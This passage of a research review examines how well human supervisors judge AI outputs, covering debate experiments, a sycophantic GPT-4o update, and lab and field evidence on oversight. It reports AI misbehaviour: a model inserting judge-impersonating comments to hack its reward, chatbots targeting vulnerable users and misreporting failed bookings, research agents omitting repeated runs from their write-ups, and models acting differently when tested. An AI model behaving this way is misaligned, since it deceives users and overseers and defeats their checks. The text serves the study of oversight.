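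Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when raters used evidence to vote on the uncertain sentences. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the aided votes came from a later round that earlier participants could join. By a third round, unaided raters had improved from 75.1% to 82.7%, and combining their votes with the AI's verdicts gave 90.3%. By then, the evidence no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered accuracy. An aid that helps new raters may therefore not help experienced ones, and a one-session experiment can't detect this.

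### Debate with the text in view, and with it hidden

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate as an oversight aid, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a model trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth, even about things the judge couldn't check alone.

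The first human tests found no benefit. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired experienced writers to argue for a right and a wrong answer to QuALITY questions and to pick supporting quotations. Crowdworkers then had 90 seconds with the story. With the story alone, they answered 63% to 70% of questions correctly, depending on how the researchers had chosen the wrong option. Adding the quotations raised accuracy to 72–74%, but adding the arguments as well lowered it to 68–72%. In a later survey, nearly a quarter of respondents said they had come to distrust the arguments and ignored them.

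These writers never answered each other, which removes much of the point of a debate. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) therefore added a round of rebuttals. The researchers kept the better half of their pilot judges and allowed them five minutes per judgement. Judges were right 75% of the time when they saw only quotations and 72% when they also saw arguments and rebuttals, a difference that was not significant. When the researchers penalised wrong answers more heavily, judges abstained more often, but the arguments still made no difference.

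Michael and colleagues got a better result by hiding the story from the judges, apart from short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. The judges had no time limit, but each extra round slightly lowered their score. They were right 84% of the time after debates between people, but only 74% of the time when a single person argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% when one person argued alone.

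Khan and colleagues found much the same with language models as debaters. Human judges scored 60% with only the question and the options, 78% with a single model arguing, and 88% with a debate.

These results probably differ from the earlier ones because the judges lacked different things. Parrish's judges could see the story but were short of time. A quotation showed them where to look, while an argument gave them more to read. When the story is hidden, the debaters are the judge's only source, and each has a reason to quote the passage that the other left out. The successful experiments therefore tested judges who lacked information, and they provide less evidence about judges who lack understanding.

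The debaters' skill matters too. When Michael and colleagues replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, judges were right 78% of the time with a debate and 80% with GPT-4 arguing alone. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much new text per round and often repeated itself. It was also bad at misleading judges, who were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Skilled humans arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time.

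### What debate should have to beat

Researchers disagree about whether consultancy, the arrangement with a single adviser, is a fair comparison. Michael and colleagues meant it as a worst case of RLHF, in which a model argues for whatever will win approval and nobody contradicts it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a deployed model's answer is in much the same position as a supervisor in consultancy.

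Consultants in these experiments argue for the wrong answer half the time, but deployed models aren't wrong that often. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used weak language models as judges, calls consultancy a weak baseline for this reason. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges accepted 40% of the human consultants' wrong answers, so to average 74% they must have accepted about 88% of the right ones. If they accepted answers at the same rates from a consultant who was right 90% of the time, they would be correct about 85% of the time, slightly more often than judges of debates who were right 84% of the time whichever side was true.

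| | Adviser right 50% of the time | Adviser right 90% of the time | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind deference | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Consultancy | 74% | 85% | 40% |
| Debate | 84% | 84% | 16% |

Debate loses its lead in accuracy but still lets through far fewer wrong answers. Real judges would probably trust a better adviser more, which would raise both consultancy's accuracy and its false positive rate.

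A tougher comparison is open consultancy, in which the model argues for its own answer. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs* compared this with open debate, in which a second model argues against the first model's answer. Judges agreed with the first model less often in debate, so they were slightly less accurate when it was right and more accurate when it was wrong. Both of Recchia's studies used versions of open consultancy as their baseline. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an aid had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model. The fact-checking study comes fairly close, since raters who saw only evidence did better than those who saw the AI's verdict and confidence, but this was on sentences where the AI was unsure.

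### Judges with opinions of their own

QuALITY judges have no strong opinions about the unfamiliar science fiction stories they are asked about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already had a view on COVID-19, some of whom accepted the scientific consensus and some of whom were sceptical of it. Across 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions, debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy in both groups. Among judges who accepted the consensus but were wrong and stayed wrong, consultancy also increased confidence more than debate did (20.0% against 9.9%).

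Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose little-known scientific topics and arranged for about half of the participants in each condition to start with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a related claim, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. Participants' accuracy rose significantly, from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

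This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks. The debate group happened to start 10 points lower, so it had more room to improve. The percentages are consistent with 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges. At those sizes, the final scores differ by only about 1.2 standard errors, and 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above a coin toss. Voting helped more, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3% when Carro and colleagues combined several people's answers and weighted them by confidence. Having judges discuss the question after the debate added nothing.

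None of these groups came near the model-alone baseline. Carro and colleagues also used five commercial models as judges, which picked the true statement between 85% and 93% of the time before seeing any debate. The experiment shows that debate can shift mistaken beliefs, but a participant who simply copied any of these models would have been more accurate than every group that used an aid.

### Putting the aid under pressure

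An aid that works with an off-the-shelf model may fail once the model has been rewarded in training for winning over the people who use the aid. Bowman, Recchia, Jain, Carro and their colleagues all used models that had not been trained on their supervisors' verdicts. Parrish's writers earned bonuses for convincing judges, and Michael's debaters competed on a leaderboard, so both groups had some incentive to find tricks that work. But a few dozen people adapting over several months search for them far less thoroughly than reinforcement learning does.

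Khan and colleagues applied some optimization pressure by sampling several arguments and keeping the one that a model playing the judge found most persuasive. With GPT-4-Turbo as the final judge, more persuasive consultants lowered the judge's accuracy, while more persuasive debaters raised it. Selection helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. These results are probably the best reason to prefer debate, because they suggest that pressure that makes one oversight aid worse can make another better. However, the pressure was mild, since picking the best of 16 arguments gives a KL divergence of only about 1.8 nats. The accuracy curves also come from a model judge rather than people.

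*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) went further and trained the debaters, again with a language model judging. It compared them with models trained for double consultancy, in which two advisers argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. The two formats look identical to a judge when each side gets only one turn, but by halfway through training, the judge was more accurate with the models trained to debate. Training against an opponent apparently taught them to make arguments more useful for finding the truth.

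In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to school mathematics problems were right. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for right solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that the verifier accepted. People with limited time then checked solutions from different stages of training. They judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately when these came from later in training, and the sneaky prover's less accurately. By contrast, training a model only to get the right answer could make its solutions harder to check.

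Training against a small verifier therefore affected human judges too, helping them when the prover was helpful and misleading them when it was sneaky. The sneaky prover resembles the CodeNames model that earned a bonus for fooling its supervisor. The helpful prover's rewards depend on the true answers, so the method can make work easier to check where answers are known. Researchers would still have to show that the work stays easy to check where answers are unknown.

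The strongest test so far of an oversight aid during training involved no people. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as judge. In the baseline, the judge read each solution and decided whether the answer was right. In the debate version, a critic first argued against the solution and received whatever share of the reward the solver lost. The same model played both solver and critic, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

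The baseline model learned to hack the judge by inserting comments into its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time, and its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones held roughly steady for much longer, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. The baseline peaked at 72.6%, and training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate used a quarter of the learning rate, and about half of each batch went to the solver, so some of the delay in hacking may reflect weaker training pressure per step.

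In early runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's preference for long answers and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain a subtle error. When the researchers weakened the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict, the critic began inventing quotations and putting its claims in bold and capitals, and the judge often believed it. A rebuttal from the solver offset much of the damage, though the solver also used capitals and accusations.

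People might not be fooled by the capital letters. Invented quotations are a more serious worry, because Wen's readers accepted them even with the full story in front of them. Khan and Michael both used software to mark which quotations were genuine, so their good results with human judges don't show how well debate would work without that check.

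## Comparing the laboratory with supervisors in real use

Companies already train and choose AI models using people's judgements, so their experience can be used to check whether the laboratory experiments resemble real supervision. The judgements come from paid annotators who rate outputs, users who press an approval button or vote on answers to their own questions, and professionals, such as programmers, who review AI work before it goes into use.

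A case from real use shows reward hacking of human supervisors only if the model was both trained or selected on those supervisors' verdicts and found, by a separate reference judgement, to have gained approval without a matching rise in quality. Without that training or selection, mistaken approvals show only that the review was weak.

Paid annotators work under largely the same conditions in experiments as in real use. The labellers who rewarded copied summaries for Ziegler and colleagues were doing ordinary annotation work. The models learned from their judgments, and the researchers used their own reading as a rough reference. Users and professional reviewers, however, work under conditions that the experiments mostly leave out.

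### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI revised the model's standing instructions on the 27th and began restoring the previous version on the 28th. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

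OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Training can come to favor flattery even if nobody means to reward it. Suppose the primary reward signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the frank answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user feedback makes up 10% of the total reward, the frank answer scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 7.2 to 6.8.

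It is uncertain how much user feedback contributed to the real case. The update also included fresher data and changes to memory, and OpenAI's account includes no results for a version trained without the new feedback signal.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, but none of the tests the company ran before release measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The company said in a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

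Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against testing a model on the people whose preferences trained it. The user trial did roughly that, since it measured whether users liked a model trained partly on user preferences.

This is probably the clearest public case of real people's approval pulling a model away from what its trainers wanted. The expert testers' views were the closest thing to a reference judgement, but they gave general impressions rather than marking individual answers, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate. The case also differs from what Wen and colleagues studied, because their supervisors mistook wrong answers for right ones, whereas someone who enjoys flattery may know that it is flattery.

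### Simulated users, a few of them vulnerable

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had simulated a more extreme version of the same problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users played by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked with these users, and training then made the conversations they liked more likely and those they disliked less likely.

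The researchers generated about 128,000 opening situations in four settings. Users talked about personal problems as they might with a therapist, tried to book something through a faulty tool, asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, or asked about politics. The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

The chatbot had already been through safety training, and at first it behaved well almost everywhere. Within a few rounds it was encouraging users to take drugs if they wanted to, and telling users that failed bookings had succeeded. The booking users couldn't see the tool's error message, just as the supervisor in the work of Lang and colleagues saw only an incomplete installation log.

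At first, every simulated user rewarded the harmful behaviour. The researchers thought this was unrealistic for the therapy setting, so they split the users into a "gameable" group, who approved when the chatbot encouraged their bad habits, and a group who didn't. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encouraged bad habits only in that group. This happened even when the descriptions didn't call those users gullible.

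Standard tests failed to detect this. When 2% of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety data during training improved the benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. Using a second model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings but made the behaviour subtler in others.

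The experiment trained the model on simulated users' verdicts and checked its behaviour against a separate reference, mostly GPT-4o-mini's labels of harmful behaviour. It therefore shows reward hacking, but only of simulated users. Williams and colleagues didn't test real people, partly because this could have harmed them, and the 2% is an assumption. They argue that a small minority of real users giving this kind of feedback would be enough for the same problem to arise.

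If they are right, an ordinary laboratory study could easily miss the problem. Wen and colleagues used 35 readers. If 2% of people were vulnerable, a random group of 35 would have a 49% chance of including none of them, and screening out gullible readers, as Wen and colleagues did, would raise that chance further. Williams and colleagues point out that a paid annotator is also harder to target than a user, because the model usually has no information about the annotator. ChatGPT can store information about its users, and OpenAI has seen cases where this memory made sycophancy worse.

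### Tuning models to win votes

For their general reward, Wen and colleagues used votes from Chatbot Arena, a comparison site later renamed LMArena and then Arena. Visitors vote before learning which models wrote the answers, and the votes count toward a public ranking that matters a great deal to AI companies.

The site lets a developer test several unreleased versions of a model and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release. Picking the best version this way is best-of-N sampling applied to whole models. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, the best of 27 will be about two standard deviations above the mean on average.

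A version can score highest because it was lucky with its votes or because voters really prefer it. Singh and colleagues and Arena mostly disagree about the effect of luck. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from testing several versions, and reported about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Both figures can't be true of the same simulation, since more attempts can't lower the expected maximum. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

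Fresh votes remove luck, but they will still confirm a win that came from voters liking a version's style. The site's operators see nothing wrong with that. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, they said that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" is positive. They are right if the goal is to please voters, but not if voters' approval is supposed to stand for accuracy.

Llama 4 is the best-known example. A version labelled experimental took second place on the site. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, its answers were longer and more engaging than those of the version Meta released to the public. The site's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the votes, but each vote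 records only which answer someone preferred, with no reference judgement of which was right. The case therefore shows a company optimising for approval, but not whether the extra approval went to worse answers.

Singh and colleagues also trained a small model several times, varying the share of training data that came from the site. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 questions from the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate against a fixed competitor rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its score on the MMLU exam questions fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. The gain was therefore specific to this kind of question, but practice on similar questions can improve a model's answers to them. As Arena objected, the judge was also a language model, so the experiment can't show that people were misled.

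Later studies examined what wins votes. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from a site backed by the French government and found that bold text and a varied vocabulary correlated most consistently with winning. A longer answer may be more complete, so neither finding shows that voters made mistakes. Across the ten models in *RSI Arena*, people's ratings correlated with answer length (0.78) but also with progress on benchmarks (0.73).

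The best evidence that voters reward more than presentation comes from Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*. They had an AI judge score the accuracy of both answers in 128,317 Arena comparisons and estimated how much each attribute mattered to voters. Accuracy mattered most, but style also mattered, and voters' tastes differed widely.

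However, Fradkin and colleagues' statistical model assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer, all else being equal. If wrong answers win because they sound more assertive, the model attributes those wins to a preference for assertiveness. The researchers can therefore say that accuracy wins votes, but not how often voters choose a wrong answer because it is convincing.

They also simulated choosing among ten models' answers to suit each person's tastes. The chosen answers had a predicted win rate of 65% against the single model that voters liked best on average. Selecting for approval favoured models with lower benchmark scores, averaging 63 on one index compared with 70, though the individual answers may have been just as accurate.

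### Reviewers with more to review

Programmers at software companies usually submit each change to the code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before the change becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to double their output using AI, and by April 2026 the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI.

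The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

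Among the changes that a person reviewed, the share approved without comment rose from about 56% to about 69%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of careful attention, and the extra work got little of it. Some of the shift also came from company policy, since late in the period the company began letting AI tools approve some changes.

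An approval without comment isn't necessarily careless, because the reviewer may have read the code and found nothing wrong. He and colleagues had no record of how long people spent on each review. They also found no sign that reviewers were laxer with AI-written code. After the company set its target, changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and took about 20% longer from first review to acceptance.

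The study had no reference judgement of whether each change was correct. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, which is mildly reassuring, but people undo a change only after noticing a fault. If the share of accepted changes with a serious fault doubled from 2% to 4%, while people noticed only a quarter of the faults instead of half, the share they undid would stay at 1%. As far as the study records, nobody trained the coding models on these reviewers' approvals, so this is evidence of less thorough review, not of reward hacking.

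Automated tools wrote about half of the review comments, and He and colleagues didn't measure how many of these were correct. False alarms can outnumber real finds when faults are rare. If 5 of every 100 changes are faulty, a tool that flags 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones will raise 23 alarms, of which only four are correct. A busy reviewer might reasonably start to ignore the alarms.

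Reviewing AI research can take even more care. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye of the research group Epoch AI asked two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain after a correction for its slower training, and Fable didn't improve performance.

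Fable and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score. Even if a method is useless, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true result. Both models recognised in their working notes that repeating runs this way would inflate their scores. Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out, so a reviewer who had only Sol's write-up couldn't have known about them.

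Owen and Bye had to check every result themselves, and they could compare the results with the published human method. They call the repeated runs likely reward hacking, but the behavior targeted the task score. Owen and Bye weren't fooled, and their verdicts weren't used to train the models. The case shows what careful reviewers may have to deal with, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary reviewers would miss similar behavior.

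### Time, stakes and repeated exposure

None of these field cases combines real people, a model trained on their verdicts and a trusted judgement of the same outputs, so they provide no error rates to compare with the laboratory's.

| Who judges | Time per judgement | What a mistake costs the judge | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen's readers | 3 minutes | $1.50 | 48–59% after training |
| Wen's programmers | about 9 minutes | up to $8 | 46% after training |
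| Arena voters | about a minute, according to Wen and colleagues | nothing | unknown |
| ChatGPT users | unknown | possibly bad personal advice | unknown |
| Code reviewers | not recorded | faults in their company's product | unknown |

The laboratory's time limits don't look unrealistically short when compared with voting sites. In the votes that Fradkin and colleagues analysed, answers averaged 800 tokens, so two answers come to roughly 1,200 words. At 240 words a minute, reading both takes about five minutes. Someone who votes after one minute has probably skimmed them and may not have checked any facts.

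Code reviewers are harder to compare. Wen's programmers had to judge every program and generally wrote tests first, which may be more scrutiny than many changes approved without comment receive. But they worked alone on unfamiliar code, while a reviewer at a company can question the author, refuse the change until it improves, and rely on automated checks. The company reviewer also has a stronger incentive to be careful, because living with the result matters more than a few dollars.

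Wrong outputs are also much more common in the laboratory. In Wen's study, about half of the story answers and most of the programs were wrong. The company in He's study accepted 85% to 91% of its pull requests, so its reviewers presumably expected most changes to be sound and had less reason to stay alert.

Laboratory training puts more pressure on a single weakness in supervision. Wen and colleagues' models were rewarded only for winning simulated human approval, apart from the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. OpenAI's mix of rewards included signals that discouraged sycophancy, and these normally protect users. But that protection depends on how the rewards are weighted, and in April 2025 OpenAI got the weighting wrong and didn't notice until after the release.

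Field supervisors also see the same model repeatedly, which can make them better judges. OpenAI's trial users liked the flattering version of GPT-4o, but within two days of the full release, early usage, user feedback and internal monitoring had shown the company that something was wrong. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) reports that Arena's voters have raised their standards over time. If standards rise, a trick that impresses people in their first session may stop working after a few months, and a laboratory study with new participants would overstate its lasting effect. At the company studied by He and colleagues, by contrast, reviewers gained months of experience with AI-written code, but they commented on a smaller share of changes as their workload grew.

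## Judging how far a result carries over to more capable systems

Researchers run stand-in experiments to learn about systems that nobody has built yet. Getting from one to the other takes an argument from analogy:

1. The stand-in supervisors' handicap resembles the gap between future overseers and the systems they oversee.
2. The model in the experiment has an incentive like a future model's, and responds to it in a similar way.
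3. Future overseers will therefore probably fail, or succeed, where the stand-in supervisors did.

Both premises are open to serious objections, though some of these make a discouraging result worse rather than weaker.

### The handicap and the future gap

A three-minute limit like the one Wen and colleagues set is a better stand-in for haste than for work beyond anyone's understanding. An experiment with a single time limit can't show whether supervisors made mistakes because they were rushed or because they couldn't understand the work.

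| Time allowed | Misread stories accepted | Flawed proofs in unfamiliar mathematics accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 60% | 60% |
| 15 minutes | 30% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 5% | 55% |

Supervisors given three minutes do equally badly on both problems. The results at longer time limits show that haste causes only the first, so a company could solve that one, but not the second, by hiring more people. It is therefore worth giving a few supervisors far more time than the rest, even in an experiment about haste.

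The gap between overseers and model also stays fixed in an experiment, since one group of people judges one model. In real use, the overseers change little while companies keep replacing the models with better ones, so overseers can answer a shrinking share of the important questions unaided. Recchia and colleagues want researchers to test aids under conditions that will still apply when models are more capable and the problems are harder.

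Future overseers will have AI systems to help them, while many stand-in supervisors have had only the model's output and a time limit. Experiments with unaided people may therefore make oversight look harder than it will be. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a list of research problems about human supervision, allows for raters with AI assistants, where both the raters and the assistants are less expert than the model in training. The benefit of such help depends on how people use it, and UK AISI treats it as an open question whether they tend to ignore an assistant or follow it uncritically. If they follow it uncritically, a model can mislead the person just by misleading the assistant.

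### Models that respond to being tested

The second premise fitted the older experiments fairly well if future models were going to be larger versions of the ones tested. Wen and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models produced whatever training had made more likely, and nothing suggests that they had any strategy for dealing with supervisors. But some recent models reason about who is grading them and what the grader will reward.

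*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, measured how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The researchers call this dependence reward-seeking. Ordinary tests can't detect it, because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

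The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents in which the grader and OpenAI's leadership have conflicting preferences. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. The difference in the two copies' behavior shows how far the model follows the grader.

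The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 points to 78. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports the same pattern in a second test, where the model could avoid trouble by falsifying regulatory reports.

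These numbers don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, which had safety training. The invented documents also had side effects. Both copies of the early version broke the promise much less often than the original, perhaps because so many of the documents were about honesty. But the trend is hard to dismiss, and a separate result supports it. Højmark and colleagues also studied a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Its coding style shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified version.

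The usual comparison of a model before and after training on supervisors' approval could fail if the model is already reward-seeking. Such a model might tailor its work to what it predicts these supervisors will like before they have judged any of it. Both versions could then mislead people equally often, and the comparison would show no effect.

Models may also behave differently because they recognise an experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the author added a line at the start explaining that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line barely changed the cheating rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The author, who did the work in a couple of days, calls it "very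 tentative" and chose this line because it seemed the most informative of several tried earlier.

A smaller episode in the same post is closer to human oversight. Fable 5.2 appeared almost perfectly honest on a wider set of tasks. When peralice skimmed the few runs that an automatic grader had marked as cheating, peralice at first thought the grader was wrong, because the model's account sounded fine. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers in the account differed slightly from those in the code, and that the difference changed what the solution did. The grader was right, and an alert human specialist had nearly overruled it because of the model's description.

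Anthropic has looked inside its models for awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company's analysis connected such awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how those choices would have differed without the awareness. Without that estimate, nobody knows whether to adjust the audit's results up or down.

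A stand-in experiment has the same difficulty. If the model misleads people less because it recognises a test, the supervisors will look more reliable than they are. Researchers can run the same tasks with and without an explicit notice that the model is being tested, as peralice did, which takes little extra work. A large difference is informative, but a small one could mean either that the model ignores tests or that it recognised this one without the notice. Højmark and colleagues found models gaming even their tests of reward-seeking. In examples they call cherry-picked, a model noticed the contrast between grader and user, concluded that the real grader would reward siding with the user, and did so. This is partly why they changed models' beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

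Faulty reference judgements do more damage with more capable models. *Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) describes a training task whose published answer was wrong. Fable 5.2 recognised the error, but suspected that the answer key would reward the wrong answer and reasoned that an honest one would score worse. A few errors in the key are mostly noise for a weaker model, but a model that can recognise them may learn to give the answer the key rewards instead of the correct one.

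### One conversation and eight weeks

Future models may also be better at persuading supervisors. The evidence on AI persuasion comes mainly from politics, and two studies from 2026 appear to conflict.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people argue for policies in text chats with members of the public. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters then had coaching sessions in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them, which narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

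The AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared when the researchers held its replies to roughly human length and speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Under the limits, its checkable factual claims per conversation also fell from about 37 to about 12, and the number of claims predicted persuasion well across both people and machines. Accuracy seemed to matter little, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up.

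In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for 3,160 people to test persuasion in something closer to ordinary use. For eight weeks, one group's version argued against each person's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view. When the question was yes-or-no, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by about 1 percentage point, which was indistinguishable from zero, while the one open conversation moved it by 21 points. On a finer scale, the covert effect was detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

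The covert argument had less effect than the open conversation partly because it rarely came up. The chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added features to encourage economic topics. But even among people who received it, Velez and colleagues estimate that its effect was less than a fifth of the open conversation's. The covert version typically devoted 54 words to the subject, compared with 212 in the open chat.

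A supervisor is in the same position as a participant in the open conversation. Supervisors judge an output by reading the model's case for it, so they lack the scarcity that protected Velez and colleagues' users. Knowing that the model is trying to persuade them may not help much either, since participants rated the open chatbot as far more likely to be trying to persuade them and changed their minds anyway. The effects in Hackenburg and colleagues' study mostly faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, but this helps little when supervisors give their verdicts on the spot.

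Neither study measured oversight. Someone who comes to support basic income hasn't made a mistake that an answer key could reveal, and the AI systems weren't trained on these people's reactions. The lesson that carries over best is that the size of an effect can depend heavily on the test setting. With participants from the same pool and the same topic, the effect was ten times larger in a laboratory-style test than in ordinary use. The false positive rates in stand-in experiments could overstate or understate future rates by as much.

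### Why some laboratory failures understate the problem

Several differences between the experiments and future oversight make a discouraging result more worrying. Wen and colleagues' models were tiny by current standards. A more capable model could write everything they wrote, and would probably write more convincing text too. The study's readers also had the whole story on the screen, in their own language, and could understand its subject matter. If an aid can't help people find errors under those conditions, there is little reason to expect it to help with errors they can't understand.

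Results from handicapped human judges carry over best when future overseers will face a harsher version of the same handicap, and don't carry over reliably when the two handicaps differ in kind. For example, debate helped judges who couldn't see the story they were asked about, but not judges who were short of time. A researcher who assumed that time pressure was the milder handicap would have seen debate fail there and given up on it too early.

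An aid can also fail because the model providing it is too weak. Michael and colleagues' judges benefited from debates between skilled people but not from debates between copies of GPT-4, though a more capable model might debate well enough to help. A more capable model can also earn more approval by answering correctly. If it can answer nearly every question, it gains less from bluffing than a model whose training data left out most of the story.

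Successes carry over less well than failures. In its research agenda, UK AISI's alignment team warns that tasks people can easily oversee may be unusually favourable to alignment methods, and so may systematically hide the ways those methods fail. Every stand-in experiment uses such tasks because it needs a reference judgement. A method may therefore succeed in these experiments only because the tasks favour it, whereas a failure occurs despite that advantage.

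### Arguing from the mechanism

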